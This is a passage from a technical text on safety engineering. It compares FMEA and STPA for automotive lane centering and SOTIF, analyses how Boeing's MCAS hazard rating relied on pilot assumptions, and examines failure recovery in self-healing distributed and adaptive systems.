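In the last step, the analysts checked 26 categories of cause against the components and connections in the loop and found 1,005 causal factors. That is nearly five times the number of faults in the FMEA, but STPA did not necessarily find five times as many dangers. About 60% of the causal factors (601) are physical disturbances, such as electrical interference, vibration, moisture and heat from outside or from neighboring parts, which an FMEA could also list. Only 29 are software errors, and another 27 concern a wrong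 or incomplete internal model or calibration.

### The same hazard in both methods

The table compares sample entries for one hazard: the system steers too little, and the car leaves its lane.

| | FMEA | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | The control module | The command to adjust the car's position |
| What goes wrong | The module fails to calculate the correction | The module does not command a correction that would bring the car back toward its path |
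| Related entries | Other failure modes of the module and other parts | The correction comes too late, is too weak or stops too soon |
| Causes | Hardware fault; short or break inside the module; broken or shorted input or output wiring; failed signal connector; software crash from corrupted settings; mistake in the algorithm | Any component or connection in the loop, or an interaction with another vehicle system |

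The FMEA row is more useful to someone building or repairing the module, because it lists specific things to check. It also separates causes that need different responses, such as corrupted settings and a broken wire.

The STPA entry makes it easier to find a module that calculates correctly from an incorrect model of the situation. Becker and colleagues give an example for the opposite hazard, too much steering. The car's stability control is already turning the car by braking the wheels on one side. The lane-centering module does not account for this and commands the full correction, so the car turns too far. Their other two examples, a loose connection to the lane sensors and electrical interference with the speed signal, are ordinary faults that would fit easily into an FMEA.

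### From findings to requirements

The team turned the five hazards into five safety goals:

- prevent too little steering that takes the car out of its lane
- prevent too much steering that does the same
- prevent an unexpected loss of lane centering
- ensure a proper transfer of control between driver and system
- coordinate steering with the car's other systems

They used these goals and the two analyses to derive 47 functional safety requirements under ISO 26262. They added 26 more outside that part of the standard, covering areas such as cybersecurity and sensor calibration checks. Of the 73 requirements, 34 apply to the control module.

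It is hard to tell how much each method contributed. The report's abstract credits all 73 requirements to STPA, while the main text credits both methods, along with industry practice. The requirement tables link each entry to a safety goal but not to the method that produced it. The FMEA was not an independent test, because it was used to find causes of hazards the HAZOP and STPA had already identified.

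The requirements also leave some important figures undefined. For example, the module must calculate a correction within "TBD seconds", and the system must disengage within "TBD seconds" of the driver's request. A generic study cannot supply these figures, but recovery depends on them. For many serious faults, there is well under a second to detect and handle the problem.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

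Becker and colleagues call a design fail-safe if it detects any single electronic fault and moves to a safe state. (The dependability taxonomy uses the term more broadly.) Two controllers can be enough for this, because the system stops steering if their results disagree, without determining which one is wrong.

A fail-operational design keeps steering after the first fault. It can use three controllers that vote, so that the two in agreement overrule the third, or two units, each of which shuts itself down if it detects its own fault. If a second fault occurs, the system must still be able to reach a safe state.

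Higher levels of automation need fail-operational designs because a simple fail-safe design falls back to manual steering, which requires an attentive driver who can take the wheel immediately. A Level 3 driver needs time to take over, and some Level 4 and 5 designs have no steering wheel. After a fault, the car must therefore keep steering itself until somebody takes over or it has stopped.

Becker and colleagues consider the simplest fail-safe design generally suitable only for Level 1 and for Level 2 with an attentive driver. An intermediate design combines a fail-safe controller with a backup way to turn the car. This design could calculate the car's path for a short time ahead and follow it while the driver takes over, which may be enough for Level 3. Extra controllers alone do not make a car fail-operational, because one fault in a steering system without a backup would still disable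 lane centering.

The study gives six examples of safe states:

| Safe state | Where it applies | Example of a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the system to certain roads or speeds | All levels | A fault limits how strongly the car can steer |
| Switch to a simpler lane-keeping or warning system | All levels, if the car has a steering wheel | The calculation of the reference path fails |
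| Disengage after a set time | All levels, if the car has a steering wheel | One of three redundant elements fails |
| Disengage immediately | Level 1, and Level 2 with an attentive driver | An element without a backup fails |
| Slow down and steer to the roadside | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and Levels 3 to 5 | Two of three redundant elements fail |
| Slow down and stop in the lane with hazard lights on | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and Levels 3 to 5 | All the redundant elements fail |

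Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, but it may be better than continuing at full speed with a system that can no longer steer. "Safe" here means that the remaining risk is acceptable compared with the alternatives.

The warnings follow the same order. An amber light can accompany the first three states, and a red light, a chime and a message can accompany the last three. A vibrating seat or steering wheel can supplement these signals, since a Level 3 driver may not be looking at the dashboard. The lane-centering system must also receive confirmation that the warning was issued, because a broken display could otherwise leave the driver unaware of the handover.

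Becker and colleagues also used both analyses to choose faults for example tests. In one, the tester breaks the connection between the control module and the dashboard while the driver is not paying attention. The system should detect the fault and keep steering until the driver is attentive again, or enter a suitable safe state. Causing faults on purpose to test recovery is called fault injection. The study only proposes the tests, so it doesn't show that a real system would pass them.

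### When the sensors work but misread the road

The safe states above help only if the system detects a problem. A fault-free camera can fail to detect a lane line under snow, and no electronic check will reveal the failure. The 2018 study mostly excluded such cases, although one of its additional requirements is to detect perception problems such as misleading marks on the road.

Car engineers call this subject safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied it to a generic Level 3 system for highways that relies mainly on cameras and radar. They identified 59 triggering events in which conditions exceed the limits of a sensor, an algorithm or the system as a whole, and 22 that involve foreseeable misuse by the driver. Some of the 59 are:

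| Part of the system | Triggering event |
| --- | --- |
| Camera | Something covers the lane markings, or they have too little contrast with the pavement |
| Camera | The road has black ice that the camera cannot detect |
| Radar | A film of water on the antenna weakens or blocks the signal |
| Lane-finding software | The software mistakes skid marks for lane lines |
| Lane-finding software | The software treats an exit ramp as a continuation of the lane |
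| Object-tracking software | The markings are unclear, so the car follows a vehicle ahead that is swerving |

The system could guard against following the swerving vehicle by first comparing that vehicle's path with nearby landmarks. For black ice, it could compare its planned path with the car's actual path, which does not require the camera to detect the ice. Like Parker's response to light on its limb sensors, this check detects the effect without identifying the cause, but the car may already be sliding by then.

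Redundant sensors offer less protection here than against broken electronics, because a single condition can cause a common-cause failure without breaking any sensor. In *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Rau, Becker and Brewer describe snow that covers the lane markings and sticks to the car's radar. The camera cannot detect the lane, and the radar cannot detect the guardrail that the system might have used instead, so the car may drift into the next lane.

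It also complicates the 2018 advice on redundancy. For Levels 4 and 5, Becker and colleagues rated identical redundant components as generally suitable, but wanted detailed analysis before relying on a mix of different types, partly because data from different sensors are harder to compare. This is reasonable for random electronic faults, but three identical cameras would all fail to detect a lane line covered by snow.

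For *Active Driving Assistance* (2020), the American motoring organization AAA road-tested several cars with combined steering and speed control and recorded 521 problems, about one every eight miles. Lane keeping accounted for 73% of them. Super Cruise had far fewer lane-keeping problems, but its test drivers were concerned about sudden disengagements with little or no warning. These figures describe older systems and do not separate cases where the system misread the road from electronic faults.

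Handing over to the driver is a limited solution. The 2020 study cites an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for a driver to take over from a Level 3 system. At 80 miles per hour, the car travels about 360 to 540 meters in that time. The system would have to detect the problem that far ahead, or keep driving safely in conditions it cannot handle well. If it follows a skid mark with high confidence, nothing triggers an alert, so a better warning light would not help. In the dependability taxonomy, this is an unsignaled failure.

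Like an FMEA, the analysis can cover only triggering events that someone has thought of. SOTIF engineers therefore distinguish known unsafe situations from undiscovered ones, which they try to find through analysis, road tests and simulation. If a road test reveals a new problem, for example, engineers can simulate many variations of it. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed for the 2020 study agreed that some unsafe situations will probably always remain undiscovered.

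### Should STPA replace FMEA?

Diemert and Weber argue against relying on FMEA and similar methods for software that adapts itself. They say these methods are built on the assumption that accidents start with a failed component, which suited simpler machines but misses dangerous interactions between working parts. They add that existing analyses of adaptive systems focus on the managed system and neglect the software that manages it. STPA describes a system as feedback loops, so it fits the MAPE-K design closely. For example, the shared knowledge in MAPE-K corresponds to the internal model that an STPA controller uses.

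The argument about interactions is convincing, and the inattentive driver and the two conflicting steering requests both support it. It is less convincing as a reason to abandon FMEA. The online shop's worksheet included a wrong diagnosis, two conflicting loops and a rule that ignored starting time, none of which involved a broken part. An analyst can add such rows to a functional FMEA, although FMEA gives less help in finding them. Diemert and Weber applied STPA to three systems from the literature and concluded that it is applicable. This shows that STPA can be used on adaptive software, but not that it finds more than a careful FMEA would.

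STPA results also depend on the analysts. In 2018, Becker and colleagues noted that STPA had no published standard approach, while HAZOP and functional FMEA did. They adapted the method, expanding its list of prompts for causes from 17 to 26. Another team using a different list could have reached a total very different from 1,005.

Recovery designers need information from both analyses. They can learn from the STPA that disengaging is dangerous while the driver is looking away, and from the FMEA which broken wires or failed sensors might make the system disengage at that moment, and therefore which faults to monitor and test. Doing both takes extra work, which neither of the two lane-centering studies measured.

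The 2020 study proposes using FMEA and STPA for electronic faults, and STPA and a review of known sensor and algorithm limits for misread roads and misuse. A team could run one STPA for both purposes and then sort the causes. Industry practice doesn't follow this division exactly, since the experts interviewed for the study also listed FMEA among their methods for finding SOTIF problems.

The provisional specification used in the 2020 study has since become a full standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) sets requirements and test procedures for lane changes by Level 3 systems on motorways. However, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which examines software that plans a car's path, reported that few case studies were available in industry or research. A fair comparison of FMEA and STPA would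 involve giving separate teams the same design and equal time, then checking their tables against the problems that later appeared on the road.

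## Boeing's MCAS: a severity rating that rested on the pilots

The lane-centering study gave a hazard a lower rating when an attentive driver could act as the backup. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control function on the 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Because Boeing had rated unintended MCAS operation as only moderately severe, the design did not need to protect against the failure of a single sensor.

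### A loop with one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In tight maneuvers and near a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabilizer to "trim" the airplane, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer.

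The original loop had four parts:

- *Sensor:* a vane near the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The airplane has two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
- *Rule:* MCAS acts if the angle exceeds a threshold while the pilots are flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.
- *Action:* it moves the stabilizer in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The full movement takes about nine seconds.
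- *Reset:* pilots could interrupt MCAS with their electric trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued a new command.

Each command moved the stabilizer from its current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each command and not to the total. For example, if a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each full command, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five rounds.

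On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain kept control by countering MCAS with trim. He then handed over to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The column force reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

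The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, which also disables MCAS, but the airplane was already badly out of trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes flight data consistent with the electric trim being on again shortly before the crash. MCAS issued another command five seconds after two brief inputs from the pilots.

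### How Boeing rated the hazard

A functional hazard assessment comes before an FMEA and works from the top down. Analysts ask what would happen if a function stopped working or malfunctioned, whatever the cause, and classify the effect. KNKT lists four classes for airliners:

- *Minor:* slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew.
- *Major:* a significant reduction in safety margins or a significant increase in workload.
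- *Hazardous:* a large reduction in safety margins, or so much strain that the crew may not perform their tasks accurately or completely.
- *Catastrophic:* the airplane cannot continue to fly and land safely.

The severity class sets the safety requirements for the design and determines which analyses follow. Under the certification process, only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required an FMEA and a fault tree analysis. If a condition was rated too low, the analysis most likely to reveal the error could therefore be skipped.

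In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess unintended MCAS operation. It rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, a rating that did not require a second sensor. The rating applied both to MCAS running to its limit, which was then 0.6 degrees, and to three seconds of unwanted stabilizer movement.

According to the NTSB, the rating depended on four assumptions about the crew. Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls. They would not need exceptional skill or strength to do this. They would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized. Boeing also relied on guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would respond within three seconds.

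Boeing had early evidence that some pilots could take longer to react. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator test of a runaway stabilizer in a tight turn. One test pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume some pilots would be slow and raise the rating. Boeing's later internal documents rated this failure hazardous if the pilot reacted in a typical four seconds and catastrophic if the pilot reacted slowly.

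The Lion Air crews' reactions matched part of the three-second assumption. KNKT found that the captain on the accident flight pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, and he took eight seconds to use them at the second activation. On the airplane's previous flight, with the same sensor fault, another crew pulled back within two to three seconds but needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots can pull against a heavy column without knowing why it is heavy, so a fast first reaction did not show that they would trim fully or choose the right procedure.

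### A larger movement and a partial reassessment

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds to improve the airplane's behavior near a stall. The maximum movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed but stayed at about 0.65 degrees at high speed.

Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept the rating. Its argument was reasonable for a single activation. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move farther for the same result, and the high-speed case, which had determined the original rating, had barely changed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of the testing. It says in one passage that Boeing assessed the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, and in another that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees.

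The reassessment did not adequately address repeated activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed it and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected the pilots to trim out each command. This assumed that the airplane would be balanced again before each new activation. Tracing the effects over several cycles, as in the online shop's worksheet, would have shown what happened if the pilots corrected only part of each movement.

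Pilots on an independent panel later tried it in a simulator. They had to pay considerable attention and use the trim switches repeatedly to control the airplane's pitch, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

### The missing alerts

Boeing's engineers tested the hazard by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a bad angle-of-attack reading. The test pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier, but had no other alerts to deal with.

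A false high angle-of-attack reading does much more than trigger MCAS. On both accident flights, it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and led to warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew faced these alerts before they retracted the flaps and MCAS began to act. The first officer was working through a checklist while the captain struggled with the controls. The manuals did not mention MCAS. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped identify the fault, but it worked only on airplanes whose airline had bought an optional display.

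The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for all the alerts a failure could cause when their safety assessments rely on pilots acting immediately and correctly. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action.

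The three-second figure had little support. The House committee cites a review by several countries' aviation authorities that found no studies to back the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times.

### The row as it was and as it should have been

The middle column below restates Boeing's hazard assessment as an FMEA row. The right-hand column is a reconstruction that starts from the failed sensor.

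| Entry | As assessed | With the sensor failure included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Move the stabilizer nose-down at a high angle of attack | The same |
| Failure mode | MCAS moves the stabilizer when it should not | MCAS does so repeatedly, starting again five seconds after each use of the pilots' trim switches |
| Cause | Not specified | The only sensor in use reads too high, because of damage or poor calibration |
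| First effect | The nose drops and the column becomes heavier | The same, together with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings |
| Later effects | None, because the pilots trim out each movement | Uncorrected movements add up until the elevator can no longer hold the nose up |
| Severity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Detection | The pilots notice the trim wheel, the column force or the change in flight path | The pilots may notice the same signs, but other alerts compete for their attention |
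| Response | The pilots pull back, trim, and switch off the electric trim if the movement continues | The software rejects the bad reading, limits its own commands and leaves the pilots enough control |

The severity in the right-hand column applies even if some crews would recover. The previous Lion Air crew survived, but a catastrophic outcome was still possible. The ECSS rule against counting existing protections in a severity rating would have led to the same severity. If Boeing had treated the pilots' response as a protection, it would have had to record the speed and reliability of that response separately.

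### The redesign

The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash also relied on pilots. It reviewed the aircraft's previous flight and concluded that an average crew could manage the failure with existing procedures. The agency ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

In its account of the airplane's return to service, FAA (2020) adopted a stricter principle: after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The main changes correspond closely to the entries in the corrected row:

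| Problem in the row | Change |
| --- | --- |
| One bad sensor can activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and prevents activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS can issue repeated commands | It can activate only once per high-angle event, and resets only after the measured angle has fallen far enough |
| Movements can add up until the elevator is too weak | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the airplane with the column alone |
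| The pilots may not know that a sensor is wrong | The sensor disagreement message works on every 737 MAX |

Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree follows the simplest fail-safe design for lane centering, and it suits a function the airplane rarely needs. The errors on the accident flights, about 21 and 59 degrees, were far above the 5.5-degree threshold. A smaller error, or a common-cause failure affecting both sensors equally, could still pass the check. The limits on repetition and total movement would then restrict the harm.

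Boeing had already built these protections into a different version of MCAS for a US Air Force refueling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could also disable it by pulling back on the column.

Under the stricter principle, Boeing and the FAA found another weakness. An extremely unlikely flight computer failure, unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensors, also required the pilots to act in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands.

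### Method and organization

Part of the problem was that a functional hazard assessment deliberately ignores causes. This is useful early in a design, before engineers have chosen the parts, but two causes can produce the same stabilizer movement and very different conditions in the cockpit. The FAA's guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and with the resulting severity rating, nobody had to trace the failed sensor through an FMEA.

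An FMEA probably could have identified the sensor as a single point of failure, as KNKT argues, but it might not have changed the design. Boeing's engineers identified much of the problem without one. In December 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated MCAS activations, another wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue. A colleague wrongly believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor data were faulty.

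At a review meeting that month, engineers discussed a false high reading and decided there was "no need to redesign". According to the notes, other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react, and MCAS was small in comparison. The engineers therefore knew about at least one of the competing alerts but did not treat it as an obstacle to the pilots' response. An FMEA based on the same assumption could have listed the sensor failure and still rated it "major".

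Other failures were organizational. Boeing recorded the ten-second test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but House investigators found no sign that anyone gave it to the FAA. The reasoning about repeated activation was in an email, not in the formal certification records. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Employees also planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system, because emphasizing that it was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact".

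Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and concluded that crews could manage them with well-understood techniques. It also said that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the expanded speed range, and that FAA staff had observed the function in flight tests. The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions consistent with the regulations and guidance in force at the time.

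An FAA draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no violation of the certification rules. The committee blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight, and argued that two crashes of a compliant airplane showed that the rules needed repair. The evidence supports criticism of both the rules and Boeing, because the guidance permitted an untested assumption about pilots and Boeing kept relying on it after its own test had shown how dangerous a slow response could be.

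## Self-healing distributed software: failures during recovery

Boeing relied on pilots to correct its automation, whereas IBM's autonomic computing initiative, launched in 2001, aimed to build computer systems that need far fewer people to correct them. Reducing human intervention is especially hard for distributed software, which consists of many programs working together on several machines, because more programs can fail while a repair is under way.

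### The aim of self-healing, and Koopman's questions

IBM worried that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) write that a team of programmers could need weeks to trace a serious problem, and that some problems vanished before anyone had explained them. They imagine an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system returns to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which one caused the fault, and sends a report to a programmer.

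In this example, rollback restores the service within minutes, but a person still corrects the fault. Kephart and Chess expected such systems to be very hard to test, because nobody could build a test system as large and complex as the real one.

Researchers soon used "self-healing" for quite different things. After a 2002 workshop on the subject, Koopman (2003), in *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space*, grouped the questions that any such project should answer under four headings:

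- *Fault model:* Which faults should the system heal? Are they permanent or temporary, independent or correlated, and how much of the system does each one disable?
- *System response:* How does the system detect a fault, what reduced service can it offer, and how does it return to normal? What can its designers still guarantee during the repair?
- *System completeness:* How much do the designers know about the components, and how much information does the system hold about itself? Does that information stay correct as the system changes?
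- *Design context:* Does the system run on one computer or many? Are its parts interchangeable? When does a person have to step in?

Without a fault model, nobody can judge whether a system heals itself in the situations that matter. Koopman adds that designers often understand a system's typical behavior but know little about how it behaves when something has failed. An FMEA is one way to learn this.

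### A planner that computes the repair

In *Dealing with Failures During Failure Recovery of Distributed Systems*, Arshad, Heimbigner and Wolf (2006) studied what to do when another component fails during a repair, a problem that most earlier research had ignored. In their design, each component sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to a monitor. If a component seems to be misbehaving, the monitor runs more tests. If these confirm a failure, an AI planner computes the repair.

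The planner is a search program, not a language model. Engineers give it a list of the available actions, with what each one requires and changes. For each failure, it also receives the system's current state and a goal, which can be a detailed configuration or only that a certain component must work. It searches for a series of actions that leads from that state to the goal, and other software turns those actions into a script.

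Arshad's doctoral thesis, *A Planning-Based Approach to Failure Recovery in Distributed Systems* (2006), gives an example in which a machine running part of a web application fails. The recovery plan copies that part to a web server on another machine, changes the server's settings so that it can host two applications, restarts the server, and connects it to the part of the application still running elsewhere.

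An FMEA normally contains a prewritten response to each failure. Arshad argues that nobody can write a recovery script for every state a large system might reach, so the planner produces the response when it is needed. Engineers still do much of the analysis beforehand, but they describe components, dependencies and actions instead of complete responses. A mistake in that description can affect many plans.

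### Dependencies and component states

The planner needs to know which components a failure affects. Arshad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency:

- *Hard:* the component can do nothing useful without the other one.
- *Soft:* it can still do part of its job.

Their example is a website with six components. A DNS server translates the site's name into a network address, and an HTTP server receives visitors' requests. A servlet engine calls the functions of an application server. The other two components are a database and a mail server. The application server has a hard dependency on the servlet engine, because nothing else calls its functions. The HTTP server has only a soft dependency on the DNS server, because visitors who type the network address can still reach the site.

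Each component is in one of four states: working, working with reduced functionality, working with no functionality, or failed. Suppose the database fails. The application server keeps running but has no functionality, because it has a hard dependency on the database. The servlet engine has only a soft dependency, so its functionality is reduced. The other three components still work. If another component had a hard dependency on the application server, it would have no functionality either.

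These states serve the same purpose as the effects columns in an FMEA, except that software derives them from a graph of the dependencies at the time of the failure. They do not include causes, so the planner cannot distinguish a broken machine from a bug in the application. Moving the application to another machine would help only if the machine were broken.

### A second failure during the repair

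The monitor keeps receiving heartbeats during a recovery, so it can detect further failures. If each failure started a separate, uncoordinated repair, the repairs could compete for the same resource or undo each other's work, like the online shop's two scaling loops. Arshad and colleagues therefore use one plan at a time, with rules for when to continue, restart planning or roll back. The table shows how their rules apply to a second failure during recovery from the loss of the database.

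| Second component to fail | Its state before that | During planning | During execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application server | No functionality | Continue, because the plan already covers it | Continue, because the system has already stopped it for repair |
| Servlet engine | Reduced functionality | Restart planning, because the application server needs it | Continue, and repair it afterward |
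| HTTP server | Working | Restart planning, because the servlet engine needs it | Roll back and make a new plan |
| DNS server | Working | Continue, and repair it afterward | Continue, and repair it afterward |

Planning doesn't change the running system, so restarting the planning takes only time. Rolling back takes more work once the script is running. The rules therefore require a rollback only if a working component fails and the components under repair depend on it.

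The rules for execution treat the servlet engine and the HTTP server inconsistently. The application server needs the servlet engine, which needs the HTTP server, so it is useless if either fails. But only an HTTP server failure triggers a rollback. The rules assume that a component with reduced functionality merely depends on others, whereas here the application server also depends on the servlet engine. If the servlet engine failed, the script would finish and start an application server that could do nothing until a second recovery repaired the engine. That may well take less work than rolling back, but the same could be true for the HTTP server. An FMEA of double failures could have exposed the inconsistency, and six components give only 30 ordered pairs to check.

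### The acceptance test

A script can run correctly and still leave the system broken, because the plan was wrong. After each recovery, the system therefore runs a set of tests with known answers and calculates two figures:

yield = tests completed ÷ tests offered

harvest = components accessed ÷ total number of components

The system counts as recovered only if yield and harvest are both 100%. Suppose that 20 tests load pages from the website and all succeed, but none sends an email. The yield is 100%, but the harvest is only 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, because the tests never used the mail server. Harvest is a crude measure, because a single successful test that touched all six components would score 100% on both figures, however little it exercised each one.

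If the system fails the test, it stops the recovered components, and the planner looks for a different configuration. The process repeats until a configuration passes. Arshad and colleagues set no recovery budget like the one that limits processor changes on Parker Solar Probe.

A test can also fail when the plan was sound. If the servlet engine failed during execution and is still waiting for repair, the website will fail the test even if the plan for the database was correct. The planner could then reject a good configuration.

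### What the two assumptions hide

The design depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that any component that appears to have failed has really stopped, and stays stopped until it is repaired. The second is that the network is reliable, so no heartbeat gets lost.

A busy database can pause for a minute and then resume. If the monitor has reported it as failed, the planner may already have started a replacement, and the two databases may then both accept orders and end up with different records. Before the recovery script runs, the system stops every component it has classed as having no functionality, so a false alarm about the database would also shut down a healthy application server.

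The assumption also hides the opposite problem, in which a component returns wrong results but keeps sending heartbeats. The faulty collector in the online shop, which recorded zeros for timed-out requests, could have passed a heartbeat check for months.

The other assumption is that the script always does what the plan specifies, even if the plan is wrong. This allowed Arshad and colleagues to concentrate on failures elsewhere in the system, but it leaves out half-finished repairs, in which some machines have changed their settings and others have not. Rollback is also part of recovery, so the design assumes that it always works.

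Arshad's thesis relaxes this assumption. If a script fails on one machine, for example because it cannot write to a folder, every machine involved undoes its changes using saved copies of its settings. The software then chooses a less demanding configuration and plans again, stopping when it has tried them all. But the thesis has no procedure for a failed undo, and it assumes that the monitor never fails. An FMEA would need a separate row for each of these failures.

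### What the experiments measured

Arshad tested the system on four machines running three applications by stopping all the software on one machine at a time. Recovery took 3.5 to 5.7 seconds from detection, including about 2.6 seconds for planning.

Planning took much longer in a simulation with 20 machines and ten applications. The planner needed about 61 seconds to find a first plan after one machine failed, and about 81 seconds after one component failed. According to the thesis, some applications have only 30 seconds to switch over. Planning became faster as more machines failed, falling to about 12 seconds with ten machines down, because the planner had fewer options to search. Arshad concluded that the technique can scale to large systems, but these times suggest that planning would use most of the available time well before a system became large by today's standards.

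The thesis also describes one run of a double-failure test. The machine running an application failed, and the system moved the application to another machine in 6.8 seconds. The second machine then failed too. The planner used its full five seconds without finding a plan, because no remaining machine had all the software the application needed. The system then switched to a simpler configuration and restored a reduced version of the application. The second recovery took 10.1 seconds in total.

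This is a good demonstration of falling back to reduced service. But the second failure happened after the first recovery was complete, so the run did not test the rules for a failure during a repair.

### Does FMEA fit a system that rearranges itself?

In a self-healing system, the effect of a component's failure may last only until the system rearranges itself, and may depend on which parts have already failed. Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif therefore argue in *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2006) that FMEA and fault tree analysis are "not directly applicable" to such systems.

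The example, developed at the University of Augsburg, is a factory cell with three robots. Each workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted, and the screw tightened. Every robot has the tools for all three jobs, but changing tools takes time, so each robot normally does one job and carts move the workpieces between them. If the drilling robot's drill breaks, a conventional cell stops, but an adaptive cell gives the drilling to another robot, finds a new job for the first one, and reroutes the carts.

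Güdemann and colleagues adapted a formal method in which a program checks all possible runs of a model. In a conventional system, a set of component failures is critical if it can lead to the hazard, here a cell that cannot process workpieces in the right order. In an adaptive system, it is critical only if the hazard can become permanent:

- *Conventional:* E (λ until H)
- *Adaptive:* E (λ until EG (H ∧ λ))

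H is the hazard, and λ means that no failure outside the set is present. E means that at least one possible run fits the description. EG means that, from some point in such a run, the condition in brackets can hold forever. A critical set is minimal if no smaller part of it is critical. The program found these minimal sets:

| Cell | Minimal critical sets |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional | 9 sets of one broken tool |
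| Adaptive | 6 sets of three broken tools and 9 sets of four |
| Adaptive, if reconfiguration can fail | The same 15 sets, and 9 sets of one broken tool plus a failed reconfiguration |

Each set of three consists of all the tools of one kind or all the tools of one robot. In each set of four, two robots can do only the same job, which leaves the other two jobs to the third robot.

To estimate the benefit, Güdemann and colleagues assumed that each tool is broken for one hour a week. The most likely critical set is then about 28,000 times less probable in the adaptive cell than in the conventional one. If reconfiguration is also unavailable for one hour every two weeks, the factor falls to 336, the number of hours in two weeks. The benefit then depends entirely on how reliable the reconfiguration is, so adding more spare tools would not increase it.

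These figures assume that failures are independent, so they leave out common causes such as a power cut. The model contains no actual reconfiguration program and assumes that reconfiguration succeeds whenever a valid arrangement exists, except in the version where it can fail. The controller acts only after a tool breaks, so a false alarm never disrupts a healthy cell. The conclusion that adaptation brought no unforeseen failures therefore holds only for the failures in the model.

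The Augsburg definition also treats a temporary hazard as acceptable, which is reasonable for a factory cell that can pause but less suitable for a moving train. *Timed Hazard Analysis of Self-healing Systems* (Priesterjahn, Steenken and Tichy, 2013) adds the missing comparison between how fast a failure spreads and how fast the system reconfigures.

*Analyzing Self-healing Operations in Mechatronic Systems* (Priesterjahn, 2013) describes in detail an example from RailCab, a project to develop small driverless rail vehicles that travel close together in convoys. A speed sensor fails and sends a wrong reading to a component that evaluates the speed, which passes the error on to the controller that sets the speed. If the controller acts on the reading, the vehicle may hit the one in front. The repair removes the speed sensors and the evaluating component, and the vehicle uses GPS to measure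 its speed instead.

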